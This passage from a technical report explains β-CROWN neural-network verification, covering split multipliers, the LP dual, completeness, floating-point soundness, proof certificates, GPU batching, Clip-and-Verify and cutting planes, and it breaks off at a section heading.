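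A negative multiplier would invalidate the proof. In the subproblem with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, the output is 3.4 − 2x₁ − x₂ and its minimum is 0.4, at (1, 1). Setting the multiplier of the first split to −1 adds z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 to this expression and gives 1.9 − x₁. The minimum over the box is then 0.9, a false lower bound. Wang and colleagues use projected gradient ascent, which resets any negative multiplier to zero after each step.

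The proof also requires the intermediate bounds to be correct. If the verifier used an upper bound of 1 for a pre-activation that could reach 2, the upper line would pass below part of the ReLU's graph, and no multiplier could correct the error. The intermediate bounds need to hold only for inputs that satisfy the subproblem's splits, because the proof covers only those inputs.

### The match with the linear program

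A valid bound can still be loose. Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the intermediate bounds are fixed, the bound at the best α and β equals the optimum of the LP that uses the triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron and includes the split constraints.

The proof goes through the dual of that LP, which attaches a multiplier to every constraint and not only to the splits. For one unstable neuron, let γ₀, γ₁ and γ₂ be the nonnegative multipliers of the triangle's three edges, ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z and ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). If ẑ has coefficient a in the objective, the terms for this neuron are

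aẑ − γ₀ẑ + γ₁(z − ẑ) + γ₂(ẑ − u(z − l)/(u − l)).

All the constraints on ẑ are now in the objective, so ẑ is free to take any value. Unless its total coefficient is zero, the minimum is minus infinity and the bound is worthless. Therefore a = γ₀ + γ₁ − γ₂, and what remains is

γ₁z − γ₂u(z − l)/(u − l).

If a is positive and γ₂ = 0, the multipliers of the two lower edges, γ₀ and γ₁, sum to a, and the remainder is γ₁z. With α = γ₁/a, this remainder equals aαz, which is a times CROWN's lower line, αz. If a is negative, setting γ₀ = γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = −a gives CROWN's upper line. So the slope α that the verifier tunes is a ratio of Lagrange multipliers, and the backward pass evaluates the dual objective. Each split adds one more term, whose multiplier is the β of the previous section.

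For a linear program with a solution, the best dual value equals the optimum of the original problem. In the branch z₁ ≤ 0 of the example network, the LP minimizes 0.9 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂) subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. Its optimum is 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, the same as the bound at β = 0.5.

The true minimum on that branch is 0.9, so a gap of 0.75 remains. The gap comes from the triangle for neuron 2, and better multipliers cannot remove it while the intermediate bounds stay fixed. To reduce it, the verifier has to split neuron 2, tighten that neuron's bounds or add constraints beyond those in the triangles. β-CROWN can get a tighter bound than this LP if it also optimizes the intermediate bounds, as it did earlier on the branch z₁ ≥ 0.

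The theorem also concerns the best α and β, which gradient steps may not find. The two-layer example from the previous section had the bound

0.8 − 0.5β − |1 − αβ|,

with a best value of 0.3 at α = β = 1. Suppose the ascent starts from α = β = 0, where the bound is −0.2. Increasing β alone lowers the bound, because the slope α is zero and the split excludes nothing. Increasing α alone has no effect, because β is zero. The gradient gives no reason to move, and the ascent stays at −0.2 forever. (CROWN's rule for choosing the initial slope would start this neuron at α = 1, where raising β helps immediately.) The LP dual has no such trap, because it treats αβ as a single variable and its objective is concave. In the β-CROWN form α and β multiply each other, and the result is not concave in the two together.

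Wang and colleagues run 20 gradient steps per batch of subproblems in their experiments. An LP solver would run to the optimum, so with the same intermediate bounds it may well return a tighter bound on a single subproblem. Any loss of tightness is acceptable because the verifier can process many more subproblems.

### Completeness

Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with plain bound propagation can split every neuron and still not determine whether the property holds. Wang and colleagues prove that adding the multipliers prevents this. They consider the worst case, in which the search has split all N unstable neurons and has up to 2ᴺ leaves.

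At such a leaf, no triangle relaxations remain. The network is linear there and every split is a linear constraint on the input, so the LP describes the subproblem exactly. Every ReLU has its exact line, so there are no slopes α to tune and no intermediate bounds to compute. The only variable left to optimize is β, and the quantities a, P, q and c in the closed form no longer depend on it.

The closed form is concave in β because it subtracts a norm of a linear expression in β, which is convex, and its other terms are linear in β. Every local maximum is therefore global, so gradient ascent with suitable steps approaches the true maximum, which by the LP result is the true minimum of f on the leaf. A fixed step size could overshoot repeatedly, so Wang and colleagues propose a line search, which tries different step lengths along the gradient.

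If the minimum on the leaf is positive, the bound becomes positive after a finite number of steps and the leaf closes. If the minimum is exactly zero, the bound may approach zero from below without ever reaching it. The published algorithm also stops when its lower and upper bounds on f* are within a set tolerance of each other.

The theorem has limited practical importance because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a real run nearly always finishes or times out before it has split every unstable neuron. With even 100 unstable neurons, the worst-case search tree has about 10³⁰ leaves. The theorem does establish that the verifier never needs an LP solver as a fallback.

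### Contradictory splits

Some leaves contain no inputs at all. To see what the multipliers do then, add another neuron to the first layer of the example network, numbered 8 to avoid a clash with the two-layer example:

z₈ = −x₁ − x₂.

The neuron z₈ has zero weight in the output, so it does not change f. The split z₁ ≥ 0 requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, and the split z₈ ≥ 0 requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so no input satisfies both. Without multipliers, the backward pass does not account for this conflict and returns −0.6, as it did for z₁ ≥ 0 alone.

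Now give both splits the same multiplier t. The added terms are −tz₁ − tz₈, and since z₁ + z₈ = −1.5 at every input, they come to exactly 1.5t. The input coefficients cancel, so nothing offsets the gain, and the bound is

−0.6 + 1.5t.

The bound passes zero at t = 0.4 and grows without limit. In linear programs of this kind, the dual objective is unbounded when the constraints contradict each other. Even a bound like f ≥ 1,000 is valid on a subproblem with no inputs, because no input can violate it.

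The verifier discards a subproblem as soon as its lower bound is positive, so it doesn't need to detect the contradiction. In this example, gradient ascent would probably reach a positive bound another way, since a multiplier of 1.5 on the second split alone gives a bound of 2.4. When empty subproblems do need to be identified, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the lower bound with the upper bound that branch and bound also maintains. If the lower bound is higher, the subproblem is empty.

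They also warn that a short ascent can miss some contradictions. Each unit of t raises the bound by the gap between the two constraints, which is 1.5 in the example. If the gap were 0.01, raising a bound from −0.6 to zero this way would take t = 60. Their settings allow each multiplier to move by roughly 0.05 per step for 20 steps, or about 1 in total. The verifier would then keep splitting an empty subproblem, which wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. Once every neuron is split, the line search is guaranteed to find the contradiction eventually.

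Developers are still working on ways to remove such regions with less computation. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the α,β-CROWN verifier still handles splits with β-CROWN, but its developers have added a procedure called Clip-and-Verify, which tightens intermediate bounds and can eliminate the parts of a subproblem that the constraints rule out.

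### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic. GPUs commonly compute with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits, and they round the result of nearly every operation. The proof that A⁽⁰⁾x + c⁽⁰⁾ ≤ f(x) therefore does not cover values of A⁽⁰⁾ and c⁽⁰⁾ computed with rounding.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) distinguishes two places where rounding matters. In the verifier's own calculation, rounding may turn a bound slightly below zero into one slightly above it. The deployed network also rounds, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the real-valued function f, and a correct proof about f may not hold for the program that runs.

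In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used these errors to attack two kinds of verifier. For a complete verifier, they searched efficiently for inputs that contradicted its robustness claims about an already trained network. For an incomplete verifier, they constructed networks whose architecture and weights made it return wrong results. They concluded that a reliable verifier must model rounding accurately or conservatively, both in the network and in its own computation.

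Murray's experiments isolate the second source of error by testing a certifier that is formally verified and computes in exact rational arithmetic, so only the network rounds. The certifier bounds how fast a network's output can change, which is a simpler technique than branch and bound. Murray still found false certificates for all three image networks in the test, although the input changes that exposed them were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size. At the sizes people normally verify, 0.141 to 0.3 on these networks, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no failures.

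Murray then modified a digit-recognition network by adding a bias of 10⁶ to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusting the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the network loses most of the small differences that determine its answer. Its test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a clothing network and an object-recognition network produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

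The certifier cannot distinguish the sabotaged networks from ordinary ones, because in real arithmetic they are nearly the same function. The same must be true of β-CROWN and any other method that analyzes only f. For an ordinary network and a comfortable margin, such as the 0.15 in the example, rounding is very unlikely to change the result. The risk is greater when the bound is barely positive, or when someone other than the person relying on the proof chose the weights.

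In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot see a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of most leading verifiers and their implementations, and propose a different kind of solver to close it.

The standard way to handle rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the computed range always contains the exact value. In the backward pass, each coefficient becomes a small interval, and the final minimization has to allow for the worst value in each. The resulting bound is sound, but the intervals widen with every operation.

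The widening can eliminate most of a verifier's certificates. Murray compared the new method with GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier for GPUs that accounts for rounding. At 32-bit precision, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Even after Murray modified it to allow less for rounding error than soundness requires, it lost most of its real-arithmetic certificates on three of the networks.

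Murray's own method keeps the real-arithmetic analysis and separately bounds how much rounding can change the network's outputs anywhere in the region. This reduced verified accuracy only slightly, except on the object-recognition network. The same idea should work with branch and bound. If rounding can change the output by at most δ, proving f > δ in real arithmetic also proves that the deployed network's output is positive. This would still require computing a useful δ for the much larger networks that β-CROWN handles.

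A more direct approach is to verify the network's code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. In its basic configuration, ESBMC solved 162 correctly, ran out of time on 539, and ran out of memory on 211. CBMC solved 371 correctly but reported 121 violations that did not exist. These tools account for rounding, but they are far from replacing a specialized verifier.

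### Certificates built from the multipliers

The soundness proof suggests a way to handle the verifier's own rounding with less computation. Every nonnegative β gives a valid bound, even if rounding errors affected the search for it. The GPU can therefore search in 32-bit arithmetic, and a small separate program can then recompute the bound from the resulting multipliers in exact fractions.

Suppose the GPU returns β = 0.4999871 for the branch z₁ ≤ 0, instead of 0.5. Read as an exact decimal, this is still a valid multiplier, and it gives the exact bound −0.1 + 0.5β = 0.14999355. The rounding error makes the bound slightly looser, but the bound remains valid.

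Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, sets out the general form of such a certificate. Write all the constraints of the relaxed problem as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables. To prove that cᵀv ≤ τ follows from them, it is enough to supply a vector y of fractions with

y ≥ 0, yᵀA = cᵀ and yᵀb ≤ τ.

The vector y combines the constraints into the desired inequality. Checking it takes only multiplication, addition and comparison. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses the same definition under the name "dual bound certificate".

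In the branch z₁ ≤ 0, proving f ≥ 0.15 means proving 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.75. Multiplying the split constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 by 0.5 gives this inequality, so the certificate is β = 0.5. With β = 0.4, the split constraint gives 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ ≤ 0.6, and the equation yᵀA = cᵀ fails. Adding 0.1 times each of the limits x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 raises both coefficients to 0.5, so the equation holds and proves 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.8, or f ≥ 0.1.

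The backward pass makes this correction automatically, because its final minimization over the input box accounts for any input coefficients the multipliers leave. A certificate for a β-CROWN bound therefore needs only the slopes, the split multipliers and a justification for the intermediate bounds, from which a checker can compute the rest exactly.

Contradictory splits also have certificates, named after Farkas's lemma on linear inequalities. A vector y certifies that Ax ≤ b has no solution if y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. For example, the splits on neurons 1 and 8 require −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1.5 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Adding these constraints gives 0 ≤ −1.5, so y = (1, 1) proves that the subproblem is empty. Gokavarapu shows that an infeasible system with d variables always has such a certificate with at most d + 1 nonzero entries.

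A complete proof needs the tree of splits and one certificate per leaf. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) classifies verifiers by the evidence they construct, and describes α,β-CROWN as building a dual certificate at each node of a search that partitions the problem. A verifier can construct this evidence during a run without exporting it for someone else to check.

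Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, exports proofs. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker that walks through the search tree and combines the constraints at each leaf using the stored vector. If numerical instability led the verifier to close a leaf wrongly, the check fails at that leaf and the checker warns the user. The checker needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) adapted the checker to Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so that it could run with unlimited precision. This made the checker more reliable but harder to scale.

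The main obstacle is the size of the proof, which grows with the search tree. A method that always produced short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%. These savings are useful, but β-CROWN's trees can be enormous. On one small object-recognition network, Wang and colleagues' faster version explored about 208,000 branches per property on average. A full certificate would have to store slopes and multipliers for every leaf.

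*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea closer to the CROWN family. The framework is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It does not trust external verifiers, so Lean must check the bounds they produce. Its certificate format for α,β-CROWN includes intermediate bounds, linear bounds and slopes. The format's β entry records which neurons are active or inactive, not the Lagrange multipliers. Checking the bounds on this report's split branches would also require the multipliers.

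Of 30 properties of a digit-recognition network, the Lean implementation of CROWN proved 6, while an external GPU program with tuned slopes found bounds sufficient for 13. George and colleagues trust the external results only after Lean has replayed them. The replay in this test used ordinary floating-point numbers, whose behavior Lean's proof kernel cannot check. Lean can also run a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic that supports formal reasoning, but one stage of a controller experiment then took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 in PyTorch. Because the model is so slow, it makes sense to leave the search on the GPU and use the model only for the multipliers the search finds.

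## Optimizing the multipliers for many subproblems on a GPU

Verifying a hard property can produce hundreds of thousands of subproblems, each with its own slopes and multipliers to optimize. β-CROWN bounds many of these subproblems in the same backward pass.

### The batched search

The algorithm of Wang and colleagues keeps a set P of open subproblems, which it has neither proved nor split yet. In outline:

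```
bound the whole problem and put it in P
while P is not empty and no counterexample is known:
    take up to n subproblems out of P
    split each on one unstable neuron, giving two children
    bound all the children together, tuning α and β
    discard every child whose lower bound is positive
    put the remaining children in P
```

The example network takes two rounds. The first splits on neuron 1 and closes the child z₁ ≤ 0, and the second splits the other child on neuron 2.

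Processing thousands of subproblems at a time wastes little work if the property is true. For a given splitting rule, the verifier has to close every leaf of the tree eventually, so the order hardly matters. If the property is false, the verifier can find a counterexample sooner with a lucky order. Large batches also take a while to fill, because each round at most doubles the number of open subproblems. A search needs at least 12 rounds to reach 4,096 of them.

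The two children in the first round show what a batched pass computes. After the pass has applied the lines and the multipliers, their coefficients for the three pre-activations are:

| Child | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≤ 0, with β = 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, with β = 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

The weight matrix of the layer has rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the 2-by-3 table by this matrix gives the input coefficients of both children at once, (0, 0) and (−1.5, −1.5). For a batch of 4,096 subproblems, the table would have 4,096 rows and the weight matrix would stay the same. For a convolutional layer, the multiplication becomes a transposed convolution, which GPUs also perform when they train such networks.

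All subproblems share one network, so their arrays have the same shape. The subproblems differ only in their limits l and u, slopes, split signs and multipliers, which the verifier stores separately for each one. Some subproblems have more splits, so the verifier pads the shorter lists with zeros to make them equal in length.

The simplex method does not batch in this way. It moves from one corner of the feasible region to the next by exchanging one variable at a time, and the right exchange depends on the numbers in that LP. Two subproblems soon need different exchanges, and one may finish long before the other. A GPU is fast when thousands of threads run the same operation on different data, so it does little to speed up the simplex method. The usual way to solve many LPs in parallel is to give each one its own CPU core.

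The simplex method has an advantage in branch and bound because, after a split, it can restart from the parent's solution and may need only a few pivots to reach the child's exact optimum. Gradient ascent usually stops short of the optimum, but each step updates the multipliers for every subproblem in the batch.

### Twenty steps of gradient ascent

Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of each bound with respect to its slopes and multipliers. For a split in the first layer, the derivative with respect to β is the signed pre-activation Sz at the input that minimizes the linear expression. This derivative is positive if the input violates the split, so β should rise, and negative if the input strictly satisfies it, so β should fall.

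In the branch z₁ ≤ 0, the bound is 0.9 − 1.5β − 2|β − 0.5|. When β is below 0.5, the lowest point is the corner (1, 1), where z₁ = 0.5, so the derivative is 0.5. Above 0.5, the lowest point jumps to (−1, −1), where z₁ = −3.5. Plain projected gradient ascent with a step size of 0.8 then runs as follows:

| Step | β | Lower bound | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
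| 2 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −3.5 |
| 3 | 0 (reset from −2) | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The first step already proves the property on this branch, so a verifier could stop there. If it continues, it should keep the best bound it has found instead of the latest one, because the second step overshoots the peak. The third step would make the multiplier negative, so the projection resets it to zero, and the same cycle would repeat.

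Wang and colleagues use Adam, a common optimizer for training neural networks. Adam divides a running average of each variable's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. The first step therefore has about the same length whether the derivative is 0.5 or 0.005, which helps when some multipliers affect the bound much more than others. Wang and colleagues start with learning rates of 0.1 for α and 0.05 for β, multiply both by 0.98 after each iteration, and run 20 iterations.

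With these settings, β on the example branch would move from 0 to 0.05 in the first step, then to 0.099 in the second. After five steps, β would be about 0.24 and the bound about 0.02, which is enough to close the branch. Over all 20 steps, a multiplier whose derivative never changes sign can move about 0.83. Some subproblems need larger multipliers, but an unconverged multiplier still gives a valid bound, and the verifier can split those subproblems further.

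Memory limits the batch size. Automatic differentiation must store the intermediate results of the whole backward pass for every subproblem in the batch, so fewer subproblems fit when the network is larger. Wang and colleagues used batches of 8 to 4,096 subproblems, depending on the model.

Users can change the batch size and iteration counts in α,β-CROWN. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, MathWorks lists the α,β-CROWN developers' configuration, which uses batches of 1,000 and 10 iterations each for α and β. But it also selects plain CROWN as the bounding method, so the iteration counts probably matter little for those networks.

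### Starting from the parent's values

With only 20 steps available, the starting point matters. A child subproblem has all of its parent's splits and one more, so the parent's tuned slopes and multipliers are valid in the child and likely to be close to good values. The simplest approach is to copy them into both children and start the new split's multiplier at zero.

Starting β at zero can initially give a child a looser bound than its parent's. In the network h from earlier, the parent's bound was k − 2, and the bound for the child x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 fell to k − 3 at β = 0. Adam would need about a dozen of its 20 steps to raise β to 0.5, where the child's bound matches the parent's again.

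A better starting value follows from the picture of β as a change of slope. Suppose the newly split neuron has a positive coefficient a, and the parent used the lower line αz. In the child z ≥ 0, the neuron now contributes az − βz, which equals the parent's aαz when

β = a(1 − α).

In the child z ≤ 0, the neuron contributes only βz, so the matching value is β = aα. Both values are nonnegative and make the child's linear expression the same as the parent's. In h, a parent slope of 0.5 gives β = 0.5, and the child starts at k − 2. For a neuron with a negative coefficient, zero is usually a reasonable starting value, because the exact piece of the ReLU is already at least as tight as the triangle's upper edge.

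Inheritance also takes memory, because the verifier has to keep the values for every open subproblem as well as for the current batch. With 5,000 unstable neurons, 100,000 open subproblems and 4 bytes per number, storing one set of slopes per subproblem takes 2 gigabytes. The multipliers take far less, since each subproblem has only one per split.

### Optimizing the intermediate bounds too

So far the limits l and u of the other neurons have stayed fixed, but each limit comes from a backward pass that can have its own α and β. Wang and colleagues let the verifier optimize these α and β together with the slopes and multipliers of the output bound. The resulting bound can be tighter than that of an LP that keeps the limits fixed, as in the branch z₁ ≥ 0 of the example.

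This makes the optimization harder, as the same branch shows. Let t be the multiplier on z₁ ≥ 0 when the verifier computes the upper limit of z₂. For t between 0 and 1, this limit is u = 2 − 1.5t. If the lower limit stays at −2, the output bound is

0.4 − 2u/(u + 2).

The bound is −0.6 at t = 0, about −0.37 at t = 0.5, and 0 at t = 1. A concave function with the same end values would be at least −0.3 at t = 0.5, the average of the two, so the bound is not concave in t. Gradient ascent on a non-concave problem can stop at a poor local maximum.

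The number of variables is a bigger obstacle. A network with L layers of d neurons has roughly Ld hidden neurons to bound, and the backward pass for each one has up to Ld slopes and multipliers, for a total of O(L²d²). Sharing one set among all neurons in a layer reduces this to O(L²d). For five layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 25 million variables per subproblem without sharing and 25,000 with it. Sharing can loosen the bounds, since the best slopes may differ between neurons in the same layer.

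Sharing reduces the number of variables but not the number of backward passes. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, point out that hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so optimizing their bounds in every subproblem takes far too much computation. Existing implementations therefore computed these intermediate bounds once, at the start, and optimized only the output bound during the search. The verifier still updated the bounds of the neurons it split, but the other neurons kept the triangle relaxations computed for the whole original region, even in a subproblem many splits deep.

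### Tightening intermediate bounds with Clip-and-Verify

Clip-and-Verify tightens these triangles without new backward passes. The initial pass derives two linear functions of the input for each hidden neuron, p(x) below its pre-activation and q(x) above it:

p(x) ≤ z ≤ q(x).

The verifier normally minimizes p and maximizes q over the input box to get l and u, then discards both functions. Zhou and colleagues keep them to turn each split into a linear constraint on the input. If a branch requires z ≤ 0, every input in that branch must satisfy p(x) ≤ 0. If it requires z ≥ 0, every input must satisfy q(x) ≥ 0. For a neuron in the first layer, this constraint is equivalent to the split. For a deeper neuron it may be weaker, but it never excludes an input that belongs to the branch.

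The method applies these constraints in two ways. The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box. For a constraint gᵀx + h ≤ 0, it takes each input in turn, sets the others to the values in the box that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, and solves for the limit on that input. In the branch z₁ ≥ 0, setting x₂ = 1 gives x₁ ≥ 0.5, and setting x₁ = 1 gives x₂ ≥ 0.5. The verifier then evaluates the stored functions over the smaller box, which here gives the same tighter limits on z₂ and the same bound of 0.15 as the multipliers did earlier.

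Shrinking the input box can tighten the bounds on every neuron in the network. Zhou and colleagues report that, on a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, re-evaluating the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself instead of replacing it with a box. To raise the lower limit of a neuron whose stored function is aᵀx + c, it computes

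max over β ≥ 0 of min over the box of [aᵀx + c + β(gᵀx + h)].

This is the formula that β-CROWN uses for one split, applied to a hidden neuron's stored function. Because a and g are fixed, the best β can be found without gradient steps. The bound is concave and piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input j passes through zero, at β = −aⱼ/gⱼ. Sorting these breakpoints and finding where the slope stops being positive gives the exact optimum in O(n log n) operations for n inputs.

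The same procedure can solve the first-layer split in the branch z₁ ≤ 0. In this branch, a = (−0.5, −0.5) and g = (1, 1), so both breakpoints are at β = 0.5. The slope changes from 0.5 to −3.5 there, so β = 0.5 is the best multiplier. Gradient ascent can only approach this value or reach it by chance.

With several constraints, complete clipping optimizes one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. Each step of this coordinate ascent is exact, but the procedure can stall where only changing two multipliers together would help. Zhou and colleagues compared it with the commercial solver Gurobi inside the same search. Gurobi, limited to 10 iterations of dual simplex, took 2.47 seconds per round, while coordinate ascent on the GPU took 0.0028 seconds. Their mean errors were similar, at 0.0007 and 0.00085 respectively.

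Even so, running complete clipping on every hidden neuron in every subproblem would take a lot of compute. Zhou and colleagues apply it only to the neurons that score highest under BaBSR's splitting rule, and the other neurons benefit only from the smaller box.

A small network in their paper shows the difference in tightness. It has inputs x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1, and

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, f = ẑ₁ − ẑ₂.

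The property is f ≥ 0, and the branch is z₁ ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input ranges to −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 5/7 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, which lowers the upper limit of z₁ from 22 to 2 and that of z₂ from 5 to about −2.7. Complete clipping lowers these limits to 0 and −3, the exact maxima. Both neurons are then inactive, so f = 0 and the property holds. With relaxed clipping alone, the paper's calculation gives a lower bound of −2 on f, but only because it keeps 2 as the upper limit of z₁. Verifiers normally set this limit to zero after a split, and would then verify the branch with either method.

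### What the multipliers still contribute

Clipping complements the multipliers in the output bound. In the branch z₁ ≤ 0 of the main example, neither form of clipping helps, because the split leaves the box and the range of z₂ unchanged. Without another split, only a multiplier in the final pass can close this branch.

For splits in deeper layers, clipping also depends on the slopes from the initial pass. In the earlier two-layer example, the branch z₆ ≤ 0 excludes every x above 0.5. The stored lower function for z₆ is αx − 0.5. If the initial pass used α = 1, the constraint becomes x ≤ 0.5, so clipping shrinks the input interval and the output bound rises to the output's true minimum of 0.3. With α = 0, the constraint becomes −0.5 ≤ 0, which excludes nothing. β-CROWN can retune α in each subproblem, but clipping with stored functions is limited to the slope from the initial pass.

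### Clipping with the output bound

When the verifier splits the input box instead of ReLUs, it has no split constraints of this kind to clip with, so Zhou and colleagues use the linear bound on the output. This bound already proves the property wherever it is positive, so the verifier needs to search only the rest of the box.

On the main example, repeating this step proves the property without any branching. The initial bound is

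f ≥ 0.65 − 0.625x₁ − 0.625x₂,

which is positive unless x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.04. Since neither input exceeds 1, both must be at least 0.04 in the unproved region. The new box has less than a quarter of the original area. Running CROWN on it gives a bound of −0.08, up from −0.6, and the new linear function is positive unless x₁ + x₂ is at least about 1.895. Both inputs must now be at least 0.894. On this tiny box, neuron 1 is always active, the triangle for neuron 2 has almost vanished, and the bound is about 0.35.

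Real problems usually need splits as well. Zhou and colleagues found that clipping works better after each split than before it, because the parent's constraint can then shrink each half separately. They measured the effect on three benchmarks from the annual verification competition. One consists of neural-network controllers (lsnc), one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks (acasxu), and one of networks used inside computer systems (nn4sys):

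| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Relaxed clipping after the split | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always produced the smallest tree, with 96% fewer subproblems on the controllers. But on nn4sys it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping, because the extra work removed few additional subproblems.

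The extra computation helped on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues also tried to prove that controllers for a simulated four-rotor drone were stable over large ranges of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping solved the first problem in 58 hours, and complete clipping solved it in 22. On a version with a larger region of starting states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

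The gains were smaller on image networks, where the verifier splits ReLUs. Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN with and without clipping on the same hardware:

| Benchmark | Properties proved by β-CROWN | With clipping | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 157 |

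On some smaller networks, clipping saved time without producing new proofs. For one network trained to resist adversarial changes to small color images, verified accuracy stayed at 45.5%, while the average time per proof fell from 5.26 seconds to 1.35. At most 50% of the images could be proved for this network, so at most 4.5% remained unresolved. Proving any of these would require a tighter relaxation or more splits than the time limit allowed.

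## Adding general cutting planes to bound propagation

Before any split, CROWN's bound on the example network is −0.6, while the true minimum is 0.4. Split multipliers cannot narrow this gap without splits, and an LP solver using the same triangle relaxations also returns −0.6. One remedy is to add a cutting plane, or cut, which is a linear inequality that the real network always satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. Integer-programming solvers rely heavily on cuts, and GCP-CROWN makes them usable in the backward pass. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still lists GCP-CROWN among the techniques of the α,β-CROWN verifier.

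### A zero-or-one variable for each ReLU

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To write a ReLU network this way, give each unstable neuron an indicator s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The neuron then has the constraints

ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ us, ẑ ≤ z − l(1 − s), with s either 0 or 1.

If s = 1, the last inequality becomes ẑ ≤ z, and combining it with ẑ ≥ z gives ẑ = z. If s = 0, the third becomes ẑ ≤ 0, so ẑ = 0. In each case the other upper bound on ẑ holds automatically. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) calls this the big-M formulation, after the large constants (here u and −l) that make a constraint redundant.

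Minimizing f under these constraints gives exactly f*, but solving a MIP can take exponential time. The LP relaxation lets s take any value from 0 to 1, so a neuron can be partly active. At the corner (1, 1) of the example, z₂ = 0, and setting s₂ = 0.5 allows ẑ₂ to be as high as 1.

For a given z, the highest possible ẑ occurs where the two upper limits meet, at s = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives

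ẑ ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the top edge of the triangle. Eliminating s in this way, which mathematicians call projecting it out, therefore changes nothing about the LP's optimum. That is why bound propagation normally works with z and ẑ alone.

### Why the triangles are loose

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that this encoding is as tight as possible for a ReLU whose input is a single variable. Every corner of the relaxed region has s = 0 or s = 1, so relaxing s adds no points beyond the convex hull of the ReLU's graph.

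The looseness appears when z is a function of several inputs, because the big-M relaxation depends on the range of z but not on which inputs produce a given z. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up η inputs, each between −γ and γ. If the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, their sum and the ReLU's output are both zero. The tightest convex relaxation would also give zero there, but the big-M relaxation allows an output of γη/2. Neuron 2 is this example with two inputs and γ = 1, apart from the sign of x₂, so γη/2 equals the gap of 1.0 in the bound. With 100 such inputs, the error would be 50.

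Anderson and colleagues also found the inequalities that repair this for a neuron over a box. There is one for each subset of the inputs. For neuron 2 the four subsets give the two upper limits already in the encoding and two new ones,

ẑ₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ and ẑ₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

The second forces ẑ₂ to zero at (1, 1), where the triangle was loose. With many inputs there are too many subsets to list, but finding an inequality that a given point violates takes time proportional to the number of inputs. On digit-recognition networks, adding such inequalities over a few rounds sped up the commercial solver Gurobi by orders of magnitude.

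### A cut that proves the example property

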